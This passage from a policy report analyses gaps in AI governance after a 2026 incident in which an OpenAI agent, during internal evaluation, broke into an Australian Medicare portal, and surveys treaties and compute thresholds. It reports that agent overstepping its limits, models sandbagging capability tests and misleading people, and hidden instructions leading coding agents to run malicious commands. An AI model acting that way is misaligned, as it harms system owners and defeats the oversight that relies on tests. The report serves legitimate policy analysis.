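The same documents show who knew what, and when:

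| Date in 2026, Australian time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident, after reviewing billions of evaluation and training runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public |
| 11 September | Services Australia's cybersecurity staff see the email |
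| 15 September | They confirm the weakness in the portal |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the incident |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese makes it public |

OpenAI took almost eight weeks to find the breach and another four to report it. It told ITPro that it had spent the time after the discovery "validating and investigating the facts" (*Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*). According to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, an aggregator's summary of Australian reporting, Marles met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in early September, about a week before the email arrived.

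Australia was responsible for some of the delay. The government's systems never detected the intrusion, and the notice then took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. A treaty requiring OpenAI to report within a day would have shortened the longest part of the wait, but only from the moment OpenAI noticed the intrusion. It would not have shortened the eight weeks before that or the government's delay in passing on the notice.

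Australian law gave the government few options afterwards. The country's Criminal Code covers computer offences committed abroad if the result occurs in Australia, but the basic offence of unauthorised access requires a person who intended the access and knew it was unauthorised. OpenAI says it did not intend its models' actions, so a prosecutor would have to show that it did or find another legal basis for corporate guilt.

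No court has tested whether the agent broke the law. Head Topics states that it broke no current law, but that is a journalist's summary, not a legal finding, and an Associated Press report cited by Arab48 said this was unclear. The Australian Federal Police told a parliamentary inquiry that they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that Albanese did not directly answer when a journalist asked whether OpenAI had avoided charges because it had not technically broken the law.

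OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament in October that reporting such incidents was voluntary and that they would welcome a legal duty to report them, according to ČT24's *Austrálie zpřísní dohled nad umělou inteligencí, reaguje na incident spojený s OpenAI*.

On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review and announced a new AI safety regulator. It wants the regulator to impose significant penalties on companies that neglect security, refuse independent checks of their models or fail to report incidents quickly. It plans to put the bill to parliament in 2027.

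Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes the review's recommendation on incident reporting, which is more cautious than some headlines and asks the government only to "consider" a mandatory, time-limited duty. The review also suggested a "failure to prevent" offence, which a company would commit if a model it developed engaged in harmful conduct and the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm. Prosecutors would no longer have to prove that anyone at the company meant the agent to break in. Australia already has an offence of this type for foreign bribery, adopted in 2024.

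If parliament passes these measures, Australia will have filled much of the legal gap by itself. Enforcement will depend on how much OpenAI values its Australian business. Australia has more bargaining power than most countries, partly because it is a US ally with a rich population. If a poorer country passed the same law, OpenAI might choose to leave rather than comply.

The planned safety assessments would also more easily cover a model that a company wants to offer in Australia than an experimental agent it does not plan to sell anywhere.

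### Models that nobody can recall

A government can order a company to shut down a model that runs only on the company's own computers, but it has no equivalent power over an open-weight model that people have already copied. The developer can remove the original and ask hosting sites to take down their copies, but it cannot delete private copies or add better safeguards to them. Users can also remove existing safeguards by training the model further.

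The EU does not exempt open-weight models from its rules on systemic risk. The Commission could make a developer test such a model before releasing it in Europe, and fine the developer for a careless release. But its power to recall the model would be nearly useless a week after release, because people would already have copies of the weights. A developer that published the weights from another country and ignored the EU would be even harder to deal with, since Europeans could download them anyway.

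How much this matters depends on how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in October 2025 that the lag averaged about three months on an index combining many benchmarks. That estimate is more than a year old, and the lag in a particular dangerous skill, such as finding flaws in software, may differ from the lag in general ability.

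Suppose open-weight models still trail closed ones by about three months, and a country makes its developers guard a dangerous capability carefully. Unless open-weight developers hold back, anyone with enough computing power will have the capability after that delay. The delay is valuable if software companies can use it to repair the flaws that attackers would exploit. It helps much less against a biological weapon, because nobody can develop and distribute a vaccine that fast.

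The number of states that have to agree therefore depends on the lag. If it grew to three years, one host state with good laws could protect others for a long time. With a lag of a few months, every state with a capable open-weight developer needs compatible rules on release, including at least the United States and China at present. Each state can implement such rules through domestic law, but no legislature can set them for other states.

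### Access as a second gap

A country can also suffer because it cannot get advanced models. Banks and hospitals may depend on a foreign company's model, and security agencies may want the same tools that attackers have. If the company withdraws, or its government orders it to stop serving foreigners, courts in the customer's country can at most award damages for a broken contract.

American export law could allow such an order. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration published a rule that would have required licences to send the weights of the most advanced closed models to most countries. In May 2025, before companies had to comply with most of the rule, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind it. Other governments had little influence over either decision.

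It is less clear that lacking the best model makes a country unsafe. In 2026 Australia's Department of Home Affairs told government agencies that they "do not need access to the most advanced frontier AI models to stay protected", according to iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI*. The department wanted them to fix long-neglected security basics instead, and the portal that OpenAI's agent entered was the kind of outdated system it meant.

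Later events made that advice look incomplete. In October, researchers abroad used AI to find serious weaknesses in a popular programming language, and Australia had to take several government websites offline for repairs. The home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said in November that the country should be able to use such technology to find weaknesses before others do. Good basic security limits the damage from an attack, but it does not help an agency discover a flaw that only a stronger model has found.

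Because open-weight models are openly available, they make countries without a developer less dependent on those that have one, but they also make dangerous capabilities harder to contain. If open models lag closed ones by three months, a country that lost access to closed models could fall back on an open one that was only slightly worse, provided it had the data centres to run it. A longer lag would make dangerous capabilities easier to contain but would increase that dependence.

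### Which gaps need a treaty

The Medicare case involved several failures, and most of them have a remedy smaller than a treaty among all states.

| Problem | Possible remedy | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| The victim's government mishandles a warning | Better procedures and security | The injured state |
| The developer reports late or not at all | A duty to notify, with penalties | The injured state if its market matters to the developer, otherwise the host state |
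| The evidence is abroad | Mutual legal assistance | The two states |
| Agents escape during tests | Containment rules and inspections | The host state, or all host states if competition discourages each from acting |
| Dangerous weights become public | Common limits on release | Every state with a capable open-weight developer |
| A foreign supplier cuts off access | Supply guarantees, or shared open models | Customer and supplier states |

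Mutual legal assistance is the ordinary procedure by which one state gathers evidence for another's criminal case. Australia and the United States have had a treaty for this since the 1990s, so a new AI agreement would add little. But the procedure is slow and starts only when somebody opens a criminal investigation, which the Australian police had not done.

An agreement between the two governments could fill more of the gap. The United States could promise to warn Australia within a day or two of learning that an American AI agent had entered an Australian government system. Australia could promise in return to keep the developer's technical details confidential. American law would first have to require developers to report such intrusions to an American authority, and California's definition of a serious incident is probably too narrow to cover them.

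The United States could offer the same promise to many countries, one at a time. A single treaty would be more useful to small states, which might otherwise never get an offer. Developers would also not have to learn a different deadline and form for every country where an agent might cause trouble.

Competition between host states is the harder problem, and better police cooperation with Australia does not reduce it. The United States and China could ease it between themselves, perhaps starting from the incident channel they announced in September 2026. Other countries would have to join once their developers caught up, or sooner if they were already publishing model weights that others could use to cause serious harm.

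## What existing international instruments cover and how they describe advanced AI

Governments have already agreed on many texts about AI. If these covered the risks that national law misses, states could join and enforce them instead of drafting something new. But most are voluntary, and they describe the AI they cover in quite different ways.

| Instrument | Legal force | Who takes part | Main content | Words that fix the scope |
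|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNESCO recommendation on AI ethics, 2021 | Non-binding | UNESCO's member states | Ethical impact assessment, protection of rights | Systems that process data "in a way that resembles intelligent behaviour" |
| G7 Hiroshima code of conduct, October 2023 | Voluntary | The G7 and the EU, for use by developers | Eleven actions, including risk testing, security and public reports | "the most advanced AI systems" |
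| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Non-binding | 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU | Identify shared risks, develop national policies | "highly capable general-purpose AI models" and "relevant specific narrow AI" |
| Two UN General Assembly resolutions, March and July 2024 | Non-binding | All UN members, by consensus | Trustworthy AI, help with skills and infrastructure | AI systems "in the non-military domain" |
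| Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, May 2024 | Voluntary | 16 companies at first, 20 later | Risk thresholds, published safety frameworks | "highly capable general-purpose AI models or systems" |
| Council of Europe Framework Convention, September 2024 | A treaty, binding on states that ratify it once it is in force | Ten signatories on the first day, including the EU, the UK and the United States | Laws that protect rights, risk assessment, remedies | "activities within the lifecycle of artificial intelligence systems" |
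| UN Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue, August 2025 | A resolution with no duties for developers | 40 experts on the Panel, all UN members in the Dialogue | A yearly scientific report, meetings of governments | "limited to the non-military domain" |
| US–China dialogue, September 2026 | A political announcement | The two governments | Talks on risks and benefits, a channel for incidents | "super intelligence" in the American text, "AI" in the Chinese one |

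### The Council of Europe's treaty

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 European states that is separate from the EU, drafted the only treaty in the table. According to LexBlog, which publishes law firms' commentary, the treaty enters into force a little over three months after five signatories, including at least three Council members, have ratified it. A state that has signed but not ratified the treaty has no duty to carry out its terms. The treaty's reach therefore depends on the ratifications that the Council's treaty office records, rather than on the ten signatures of September 2024.

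Each party must "adopt or maintain" measures that protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law wherever AI affects them. A state whose laws already do this need not pass new ones. Parties must also provide for risk assessment and, where appropriate, testing before a system's first use. If a system significantly affects someone's rights, that person should be able to learn enough to contest the decision and complain to an authority.

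The convention's definition of an AI system comes from the OECD and covers any machine-based system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". It includes both a spam filter that learned from examples and the most capable model of 2026. The convention has no tier for advanced models, but under it, precautions should be stricter where the possible harm is worse or more likely. A government could therefore demand far more of a frontier developer than of a firm that sells scoring software, without deciding which models are "advanced".

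Some of the convention's exclusions are important for frontier developers. The convention does not cover national defence, and states need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. OpenAI's agent was in an internal evaluation when it broke into the Australian Medicare portal. A lawyer could argue that the exception for risky testing applies because the portal belonged to a health insurance programme, but OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had read patient records.

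States also have more freedom in how they apply the convention to private companies, which include nearly all frontier developers, than in how they apply it to their own agencies. They can apply its principles to companies directly or take "other appropriate measures".

Each party reports to a conference of all members within two years of joining and periodically after that, and needs a domestic body to oversee compliance. LexBlog considers enforcement against a party unlikely and expects public pressure to have more effect. Parties should exchange useful information "as appropriate", but no article sets a deadline for warning a state that someone else's AI has entered its computers.

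### Three descriptions of the most advanced models

The G7 code covers "the most advanced AI systems", including the most advanced foundation models and generative AI. The word "including" leaves the list open, so a very powerful protein-design system might also count. The code has no test for "most advanced".

The actions in the code are fairly specific. Developers should look for risks such as help with weapons, offensive hacking and models that copy themselves. They should also protect model weights, publish reports on what their systems can do and share information about incidents. Since 2025 the OECD has published companies' answers to a questionnaire on how they follow the code, but it does not audit the answers.

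The Bletchley Declaration came out of the British safety summit in 2023, two days after the G7 code. It describes frontier AI as general-purpose models that can do a wide variety of tasks, as well as "relevant specific narrow AI that could exhibit capabilities that cause harm". The signatories, including the United States and China, accepted that some narrow systems belong in the same category as the most capable general ones. This poses a problem for any version of the two-tier view that treats "narrow" and "advanced" as opposites.

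To count as frontier AI, a system must also "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". If "today" means November 2023, the threshold is fixed, and a fairly small model may now meet it. If it means the current date, only the leading models do. The comparison is even harder for narrow tools. A program that only designs toxins is not obviously better or worse than a chatbot, because they have no task in common.

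The companies' definition at Seoul six months later kept the phrase about general-purpose models but dropped narrow AI. It also removed "today's", which makes it clearer that the threshold moves as models improve, and added "or systems", which extends the definition to products built on a model.

The Seoul commitments are stricter than anything the governments promised. Each company agreed to define the severe risks its models could pose, set thresholds beyond which those risks would be intolerable, and publish a safety framework by the Paris summit in February 2025. Each also agreed not to develop or deploy a model it could not keep below its thresholds. But each company sets its own thresholds and judges for itself whether a model has crossed them.

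At the same summit, 27 countries and the EU signed a ministerial statement about developing such thresholds. China, which had signed the Bletchley Declaration, did not sign this statement, but the Chinese developer Zhipu AI joined the companies' commitments.

Applying the four scope clauses to the same examples gives quite different results:

| Example | Council of Europe convention | G7 code | Bletchley Declaration | Seoul commitments |
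|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring software | Yes | No | No | No |
| Tool that can design toxins | If it could affect rights | Arguably | Probably | No |
| Small chat model of 2026 | If it could affect rights | No | Depends on what "today's" means | No |
| Leading general-purpose model, on sale | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if its developer signed |

Only the convention covers hiring software, and the Seoul commitments do not cover the toxin tool. All four instruments cover the leading general-purpose model, but only the convention could create a legal duty, which would fall on states.

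### The United Nations texts

The General Assembly adopted its first two resolutions on AI in 2024, both by consensus, and neither has a category for advanced models. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *UN Adopts Resolution on Closing Gap in Access to Artificial Intelligence*, the United States led the work on the March resolution, and China was among its 123 co-sponsors. China led the July resolution, which was about helping poorer countries build skills and infrastructure.

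A third resolution, 79/325, created the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue in August 2025. The Secretary-General proposed 40 scientists from more than 2,600 candidates, and the Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. Broadband Breakfast's *UN Approves Scientific Panel on Impact of AI, U.S. Votes 'No'* (2026) reports that the United States and Paraguay voted against. American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China.

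The Panel and the Dialogue may deal only with non-military AI. This limit depends on how people use a system, whereas the scope of the G7, Bletchley and Seoul texts depends on what a system can do. If a hospital and an army use the same general-purpose model, only the hospital's use falls within the remit of the Panel and the Dialogue, even though the model's capabilities are the same. The Panel also excludes chemical and biological misuse from its mandate to the extent that it concerns the military domain. The weapons talks in Geneva fill part of this gap, but they cover autonomous weapons, not the models an army might use for planning or hacking.

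### Two attempts to measure the gap

In *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the UN's AI Advisory Body checked which countries had joined each of seven prominent initiatives outside the UN. Seven countries had joined all of them, and 118, mostly in the Global South, had joined none. The remaining 68 UN members had joined at least one but not all.

The sample consisted of the OECD's and the G20's AI principles, the drafting of the Council of Europe convention, a declaration by the Global Partnership on AI, a statement by G7 ministers, the Bletchley Declaration and the Seoul ministerial statement. Several of these come from groups that restrict their membership, so the number a country joined mostly reflects which groups it belongs to. Only G7 members could have joined all seven, because one was a G7 statement, and all seven G7 countries did.

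The Advisory Body said that it had excluded UNESCO's recommendation and the two General Assembly resolutions of 2024. Including either resolution would have reduced the number of non-participating countries from 118 to zero, because the whole Assembly adopted both by consensus. The figure is still useful because the smaller groups wrote most of the language about frontier models without those 118 governments. But it doesn't measure protection, since a country could join all seven initiatives and still have no right to information about a model that had attacked its computers.

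UN Trade and Development has since given the same number, reporting that 118 countries take no part in major discussions of AI governance. This is almost certainly the same count and not a separate confirmation.

The other attempt looks at what the instruments do. The Future of Life Institute's *Global Governance of AI*, an online map by an American non-profit that campaigns against extreme risks from technology, divides an international regime into seven building blocks:

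- red lines
- safety standards
- technical cooperation
- emergency response
- benefit sharing
- compliance mechanisms
- institutional arrangements

The institute rates each existing initiative's contribution to a building block as nonexistent, insufficient or sufficient. It found no initiatives for emergency response or compliance. It defines emergency response as a coordinated reaction to events such as an AI-assisted attack on critical infrastructure in several countries. It defines compliance as reliable ways to check that states keep their promises without exposing their secrets, perhaps through features built into chips.

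The choice of building blocks affects the result. The institute took them from studies of other international regimes by Cass-Beggs, Maas, Villalobos and others, several of whom favour a treaty on AI. Villalobos also leads the institute's work with governments. Someone who expected AI to be governed mainly by national law might have added a block for domestic enforcement and found far more material for it.

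The map is also partly out of date, since it describes the UN Panel and Dialogue as forthcoming. The incident channel that the United States and China announced in September 2026 would be at least the start of an emergency response, though only for two countries. The Council of Europe convention provides for reports and a conference of the parties, so the institute's finding on compliance holds only if compliance means independent checking. That standard seems reasonable for a treaty on dangerous models but perhaps too strict for one on human rights.

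### What the Scientific Panel found

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published its preliminary report in July, a few days before the Geneva dialogue. The panel's mandate was to summarise the evidence without prescribing policy, and its members broadly agreed on the text, though not on every point. According to a United Nations press release (2026), the panel warned that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. The first full report is due in 2027.

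The Panel's main concern about safeguards is that developers do most of the checking themselves. They largely design the safety tests for their own models, and although some disclosures are compulsory, government experts mostly see the results that developers choose to share. Leading companies have begun to hold back models that exceed certain risk thresholds, as they promised at Seoul, but they define the thresholds themselves and nobody outside verifies them. The Panel concluded that assurance of safety "largely depends on developer goodwill".

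Models may recognise when they are being tested, and the Panel reported growing evidence that some mislead people about what they can do. A treaty that relied on capability tests would be vulnerable to this, because if a model deliberately performed badly in a test for dangerous skills, even an honest outside inspector could underestimate its capability.

Agents create further difficulties because their behaviour can depend heavily on what they encounter after release. In one set of experiments, attackers hid instructions in documents and code that AI coding agents would read. In the worst case, the agents ran malicious commands in 84% of attempts. The Panel therefore wants evaluators to test the deployed system, including its tools, surroundings and users, and not just the model.

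The Panel thought that developers cannot yet prevent enough misuse even of closed models, which they control far more than open-weight ones. None of the instruments in the table limits when a company may publish a model's weights, although a company that kept its Seoul promise would hold back a model that exceeded the company's own thresholds.

The Panel found more than 40 types of governance instrument, from binding laws to codes of ethics. They were fragmented, mostly at company level, and rarely came with any measure of whether they worked. The number of instruments is therefore poor evidence that the risks are under control. The Panel acknowledged that it also had little evidence on their effectiveness.

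The Panel wrote that "most instruments needed already exist" and that the open question was how to apply them, which seems to count against a new treaty. It probably meant kinds of instrument that other industries have long used, such as incident reports, audits and liability rules. That would fit its complaint that countries lack comparable standards for evaluating models and a shared mechanism for managing risk. It described the existing forums, including the safety summits and the network of AI safety institutes, as partial and ad hoc, and called a UN platform "one promising option" for regular talks.

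Yoshua Bengio co-chairs the Panel and also led the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, so agreement between the two reports is somewhat weaker evidence than agreement between two independent ones. The Panel's breadth still adds some weight to its findings, since its 40 members include scientists from the United States, China and Russia.

### The November vote

In late November 2026 the General Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic questions, voted 79 to 57 to approve a Russian draft resolution supporting the Panel and the Dialogue. Russian reports, including CNews's, give 42 abstentions, while EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), which cites the UN's press release, gives 47. The higher figure is more plausible because it brings the total to 183 states, about as many as took part in other votes at that meeting.

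Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored the draft. Its 13 paragraphs exclude military AI, affirm the UN's role in discussing AI for development, and set no rules for developers of advanced models. Russia's deputy UN ambassador said the draft also warned against a few companies and states monopolising the technology. The full Assembly was due to consider it in December, and it would not be binding even if adopted.

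EU members were among the 57 countries that voted against, but they had supported the Panel's appointment in February, so not all 57 opposed the UN's work on AI. According to EconoTimes, Ireland objected on the EU's behalf that the draft departed from an earlier commitment and tried to influence a separate UN process on digital policy. Canada, also speaking for Australia and New Zealand, objected mainly on procedural grounds. The United States complained that the text favoured particular technologies.

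Some other votes are also hard to read as support or opposition. Mexico voted in favour but asked states to respect the existing mandates of the Panel and the Dialogue. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured money for poorer countries to participate meaningfully in the next dialogue, which would require paying for staff and travel.

The vote still shows how quickly agreement can disappear. The Assembly adopted two AI resolutions without a vote in 2024, but in 2026 its members could not agree on a text praising bodies that nearly all of them had accepted. A binding text on frontier developers would require far more of its parties.

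### "Super intelligence" and "AI"

After President Trump and Xi Jinping met in September 2026, the White House published a fact sheet announcing a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next meeting by November, and a channel between the two governments for "SI incidents" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The White House also said both sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term. China's statement the next day described the talks as an AI dialogue.

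The mismatch has no legal effect now because the two statements are separate political announcements, but it would matter in a treaty. Suppose the two countries promised to warn each other within 24 hours of any serious incident, and the English text said "super intelligence" where the Chinese text said "artificial intelligence". A Chinese company's agent then breaks into an American hospital's records.

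Under the Chinese text, Beijing has to give the warning. Under the English text, its duty depends on what "super intelligence" means. If the term is another name for AI, as the White House said, the duty is the same. But for decades researchers have used "superintelligence" for a system that far exceeds people at almost everything. Beijing could choose that meaning and argue that the agent did not meet it, and Washington could do the same if an American agent got into a Chinese database.

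The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties presumes that a treaty term has the same meaning in each official language. If a difference remains, interpreters should adopt the meaning that best reconciles the texts in view of the treaty's purpose. China is a party to the convention, and the United States accepts much of it as customary law without being a party. The White House fact sheet would be useful evidence that both governments meant AI in general.

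That would settle the disagreement about wording but leave the duty far too broad. If "super intelligence" covers all AI, a robotaxi crash or a failure in a bank's scoring software might also require a warning within 24 hours, and officials would soon stop reading the warnings. If the term has its older meaning, the duty might cover no system that now exists. Neither reading identifies the advanced models that both governments are presumably worried about.

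The drafters could avoid the problem by defining the incident instead of the technology. They might require a warning whenever any AI system enters a government network without permission or disables essential services. The memorandum that set up the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow provided for its use "in time of emergency" without saying what counted as one. Berkowitz notes that the AI channel has no agreed trigger yet either. A voluntary channel can work without one, but a state cannot breach a duty to warn if nobody knows when the duty applies.

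### Rules, members and checks

The existing instruments leave gaps in rules, membership and verification, but only some of these concern advanced models in particular.

| What is missing | Kind of gap | Which AI it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| A binding international duty to test, contain and secure models | Rules | Mainly advanced models |
| A deadline for warning a foreign victim | Rules | Any AI that can do damage across borders |
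| Common limits on publishing dangerous weights | Rules | Advanced models and some narrow biological tools |
| Military uses, in the UN's AI texts | Rules | All AI |
| A say for most countries in the smaller groups | Membership | All AI |
| An AI treaty that binds both the United States and China | Membership | Mainly advanced models |
| An international right to check developers' tests | Verification | Mainly advanced models |
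| Independent checks on what treaty parties report | Verification | All AI |

Which of the two membership gaps matters more depends on the treaty's subject. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, institutions in the United States produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, those in China 35 and those in the rest of the world 13. The United States and China therefore accounted for about 88% of the total. A treaty on how developers train and contain their models could cover most of this work with only those two countries as members, but would cover very little of it if 118 new countries joined and those two did not. The 118 countries matter much more for a treaty about who benefits from AI or about people's rights against their own governments.

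The lack of verification is probably the hardest gap to close. States could write a rule on containment in a few months, because the companies have already published frameworks to copy. Checking compliance requires both access to developers' computers and staff and tests that a model cannot cheat. The Panel found that neither was in place.

Some of the missing rules do not need a definition of advanced AI. A duty to warn a foreign victim can depend on the damage, and limits on publishing model weights would have to cover some narrow tools anyway. Duties on training, containment and inspection do need a definition, because they have to apply before any damage occurs. Phrases such as "the most advanced AI systems" have caused little trouble so far because no authority has had to decide whether a particular model qualifies. But a company that could be fined for starting a training run without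 permission would need to know beforehand whether its model qualified.

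## Defining advanced models by training compute

The EU, California, New York and Illinois all use training compute to decide which models are advanced enough for special rules. A developer can calculate the figure from its plans, so it can tell before training whether a law will apply. But training compute measures the work that goes into a model, while lawmakers mostly worry about what the model can do.

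### Why lawmakers count operations

Developers reserve chips and choose a model's size well before a large training run begins, so they can estimate its training compute before there is a model to test for dangerous abilities. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) therefore ask them to make this estimate before training starts and to notify the Commission within two weeks if they expect to cross the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

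Training compute is also a single number. Officials in two countries could disagree about whether a model is among "the most advanced", but they should get similar answers when they calculate its training compute from the same figures. The Commission decided against listing the tasks that a general-purpose model must be able to do, because the models and their uses vary too much.

A high threshold also exempts small developers, which cannot afford the largest training runs. The California Legislature wrote in *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) that it wanted to warn the public about the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". It accepted that these companies' models might pose catastrophic risks in future, and that the state might then need another law.

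These advantages depend on compute being related to ability. Researchers have found that language models get better at predicting text, in a fairly regular way, as developers increase model size and the amount of data together. This relationship holds most reliably among models that use similar methods and date from about the same time, and much less reliably across several years.

### Working out the number

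For most language models, a simple formula gives a good estimate of training compute:

C ≈ 6ND

C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more per parameter.

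Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. That is 3.6 times the EU's threshold for systemic risk and a little over a third of California's. Meta reported using 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train Llama 3.1 405B, which is about this size.

If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, the formula should count only those. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion for each token, and its developer trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula therefore gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the EU's threshold. Counting all 671 billion parameters would give about 6 × 10^25 FLOP and wrongly put the model far above it.

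Developers can also estimate training compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the running time in seconds, the maximum speed of each chip and the share of that speed they achieve in practice. For example, 20,000 chips that run for 100 days at 40% of a maximum of 10^15 operations per second perform about 6.9 × 10^25 operations.

The European Commission accepts either method and allows an error of 30%. If a developer reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP, the true figure could be as high as 1.04 × 10^25, just over the threshold. An error of this size matters only for models close to it, and the efficiency gains described below are far larger.

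### The EU's two thresholds

The AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays "significant generality", competently performs "a wide range of distinct tasks", and can be built into a variety of other systems. The definition includes no numerical threshold. Models still in research or development before a market release are exempt.

The Commission's guidelines add a rough test. A model probably counts as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can either generate language or generate images or video from text. The Commission first proposed 10^22, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the two versions. It raised the figure after deciding that several of its smaller reference models, which academic groups and non-profits had built for research, did not represent the models it wanted to regulate.

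The test can misclassify models in both directions, and the guidelines allow for this. A model that does only one task, such as transcribing speech, playing chess or modelling the weather, is not general-purpose even if it took 10^24 FLOP to train. A model trained with less than 10^23 FLOP can qualify if it is unusually versatile. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say on what the Act means. In a review of these definitions for Aspen Digital, an American policy programme, Lenhart, Adams and colleagues point out that the Commission did not explain how well a model must do a task to do it "competently".

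The European Commission's *Article 51*, an online copy of that provision of the Act, classifies a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities". The Act defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer can try to rebut this presumption.

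Under the procedure in the European Commission's *Article 52*, the developer sends its arguments with the notification and must show that the model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk. It could submit test results, or forecasts of them if the model is still in training. Under the Commission's guidelines, it cannot rely on its safety measures, since a dangerous model with good safeguards still needs supervision. The developer's duties continue while the Commission decides. After the Commission accepts the arguments, the developer must notify it again if the facts change substantially.

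The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk, on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel. Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models with Systemic Risk* reproduces the factors the Commission must consider, which include compute, the number of parameters, and the quality or size of the training data. A developer can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

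The Commission can change the number without a new Act, and must do so when necessary to keep up with the technology, though the European Parliament or the member states' governments can object. The Commission had not changed it by 27 July 2026, the date of the consolidated text and the day the EU's first substantive amendments to the Act took effect. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), those amendments delayed many rules on high-risk systems but left the rules on general-purpose models on schedule.

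### The American threshold of 10^26

California's law defines a "foundation model" as one that is trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output and adaptable to many different tasks. A foundation model is a "frontier model" if its training took more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, whereas the EU's Act mentions only floating-point ones. The total includes the original training run, later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by rewarding good results) and other material changes by the developer.

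The heaviest duties apply to a "large frontier developer", whose revenue, including that of affiliated companies, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. A start-up with revenue of $50 million and a model trained with more than 10^26 operations would still have to publish basic information about the model and report critical incidents, but it would not have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk.

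New York and Illinois have followed the same pattern. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that the Illinois law closely follows the definitions and thresholds in California's law and New York's amended RAISE Act. The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) defines foundation models, frontier models and large frontier developers in almost the same words as California's law. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* confirms that the Act's threshold is 10^26.

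All three states adopted the reporting threshold from the rescinded 2023 executive order. The order also set a lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

| Text | Threshold | Other conditions | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines, general-purpose model | 10^23 | Generates language, or images or video from text | In use, but not binding |
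| EU AI Act, systemic risk | 10^25 | Must be a general-purpose model | In force; developers can rebut the presumption |
| California, SB 53 | 10^26 | Foundation model; heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | In force |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | 10^26 | Similar to California's | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 10^26 | Similar to California's | Enacted in 2026 |
| US order of 2023, most models | 10^26 | None for reporting | Rescinded |
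| US order of 2023, biological models | 10^23 | Trained mainly on biological sequences | Rescinded |

The order's biological threshold would have covered ESM3, a protein model that the American company EvolutionaryScale announced in 2024. ESM3 took about 10^24 FLOP to train, ten times the biological threshold but only a hundredth of the general one. None of the three state laws has a separate biological threshold, and ESM3 would probably not be covered under the EU's rough test either, because it generates proteins and not language. A treaty could restore the lower threshold, but many of the narrow biological tools discussed earlier are trained with too little compute to reach even that.

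### How quickly a fixed number becomes outdated

Better training methods let developers reach the same ability with less compute. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), by Anson Ho of Epoch AI and colleagues, used more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 to measure this effect. It estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold reduction each year. The uncertainty range was wide, from about 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold a year.

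In December 2025, Ho and a different group of coauthors published *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which put models that had taken different tests on one scale. Its estimates of the efficiency gain were higher than earlier ones but broadly consistent with them.

Aaron Scher, of the governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), got a much higher figure the same month. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, he looked at models from 2023 to 2025 that reached a given level of ability with less compute than any before them. He estimated a gain of 16 to 60 times a year, but called his analysis quick and warned that it might contain major mistakes.

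Scher's figure includes improvements made after the main training run, which the 2024 study mostly left out. Some of the gain may also come from small models that learned from the outputs of larger ones. That would make the figure a poor measure of how much algorithms have improved, but it matters little for a legal threshold, because a capable model trained with little compute falls below the threshold either way. If developers had tuned their models to do well on the tests, the real gain would be smaller.

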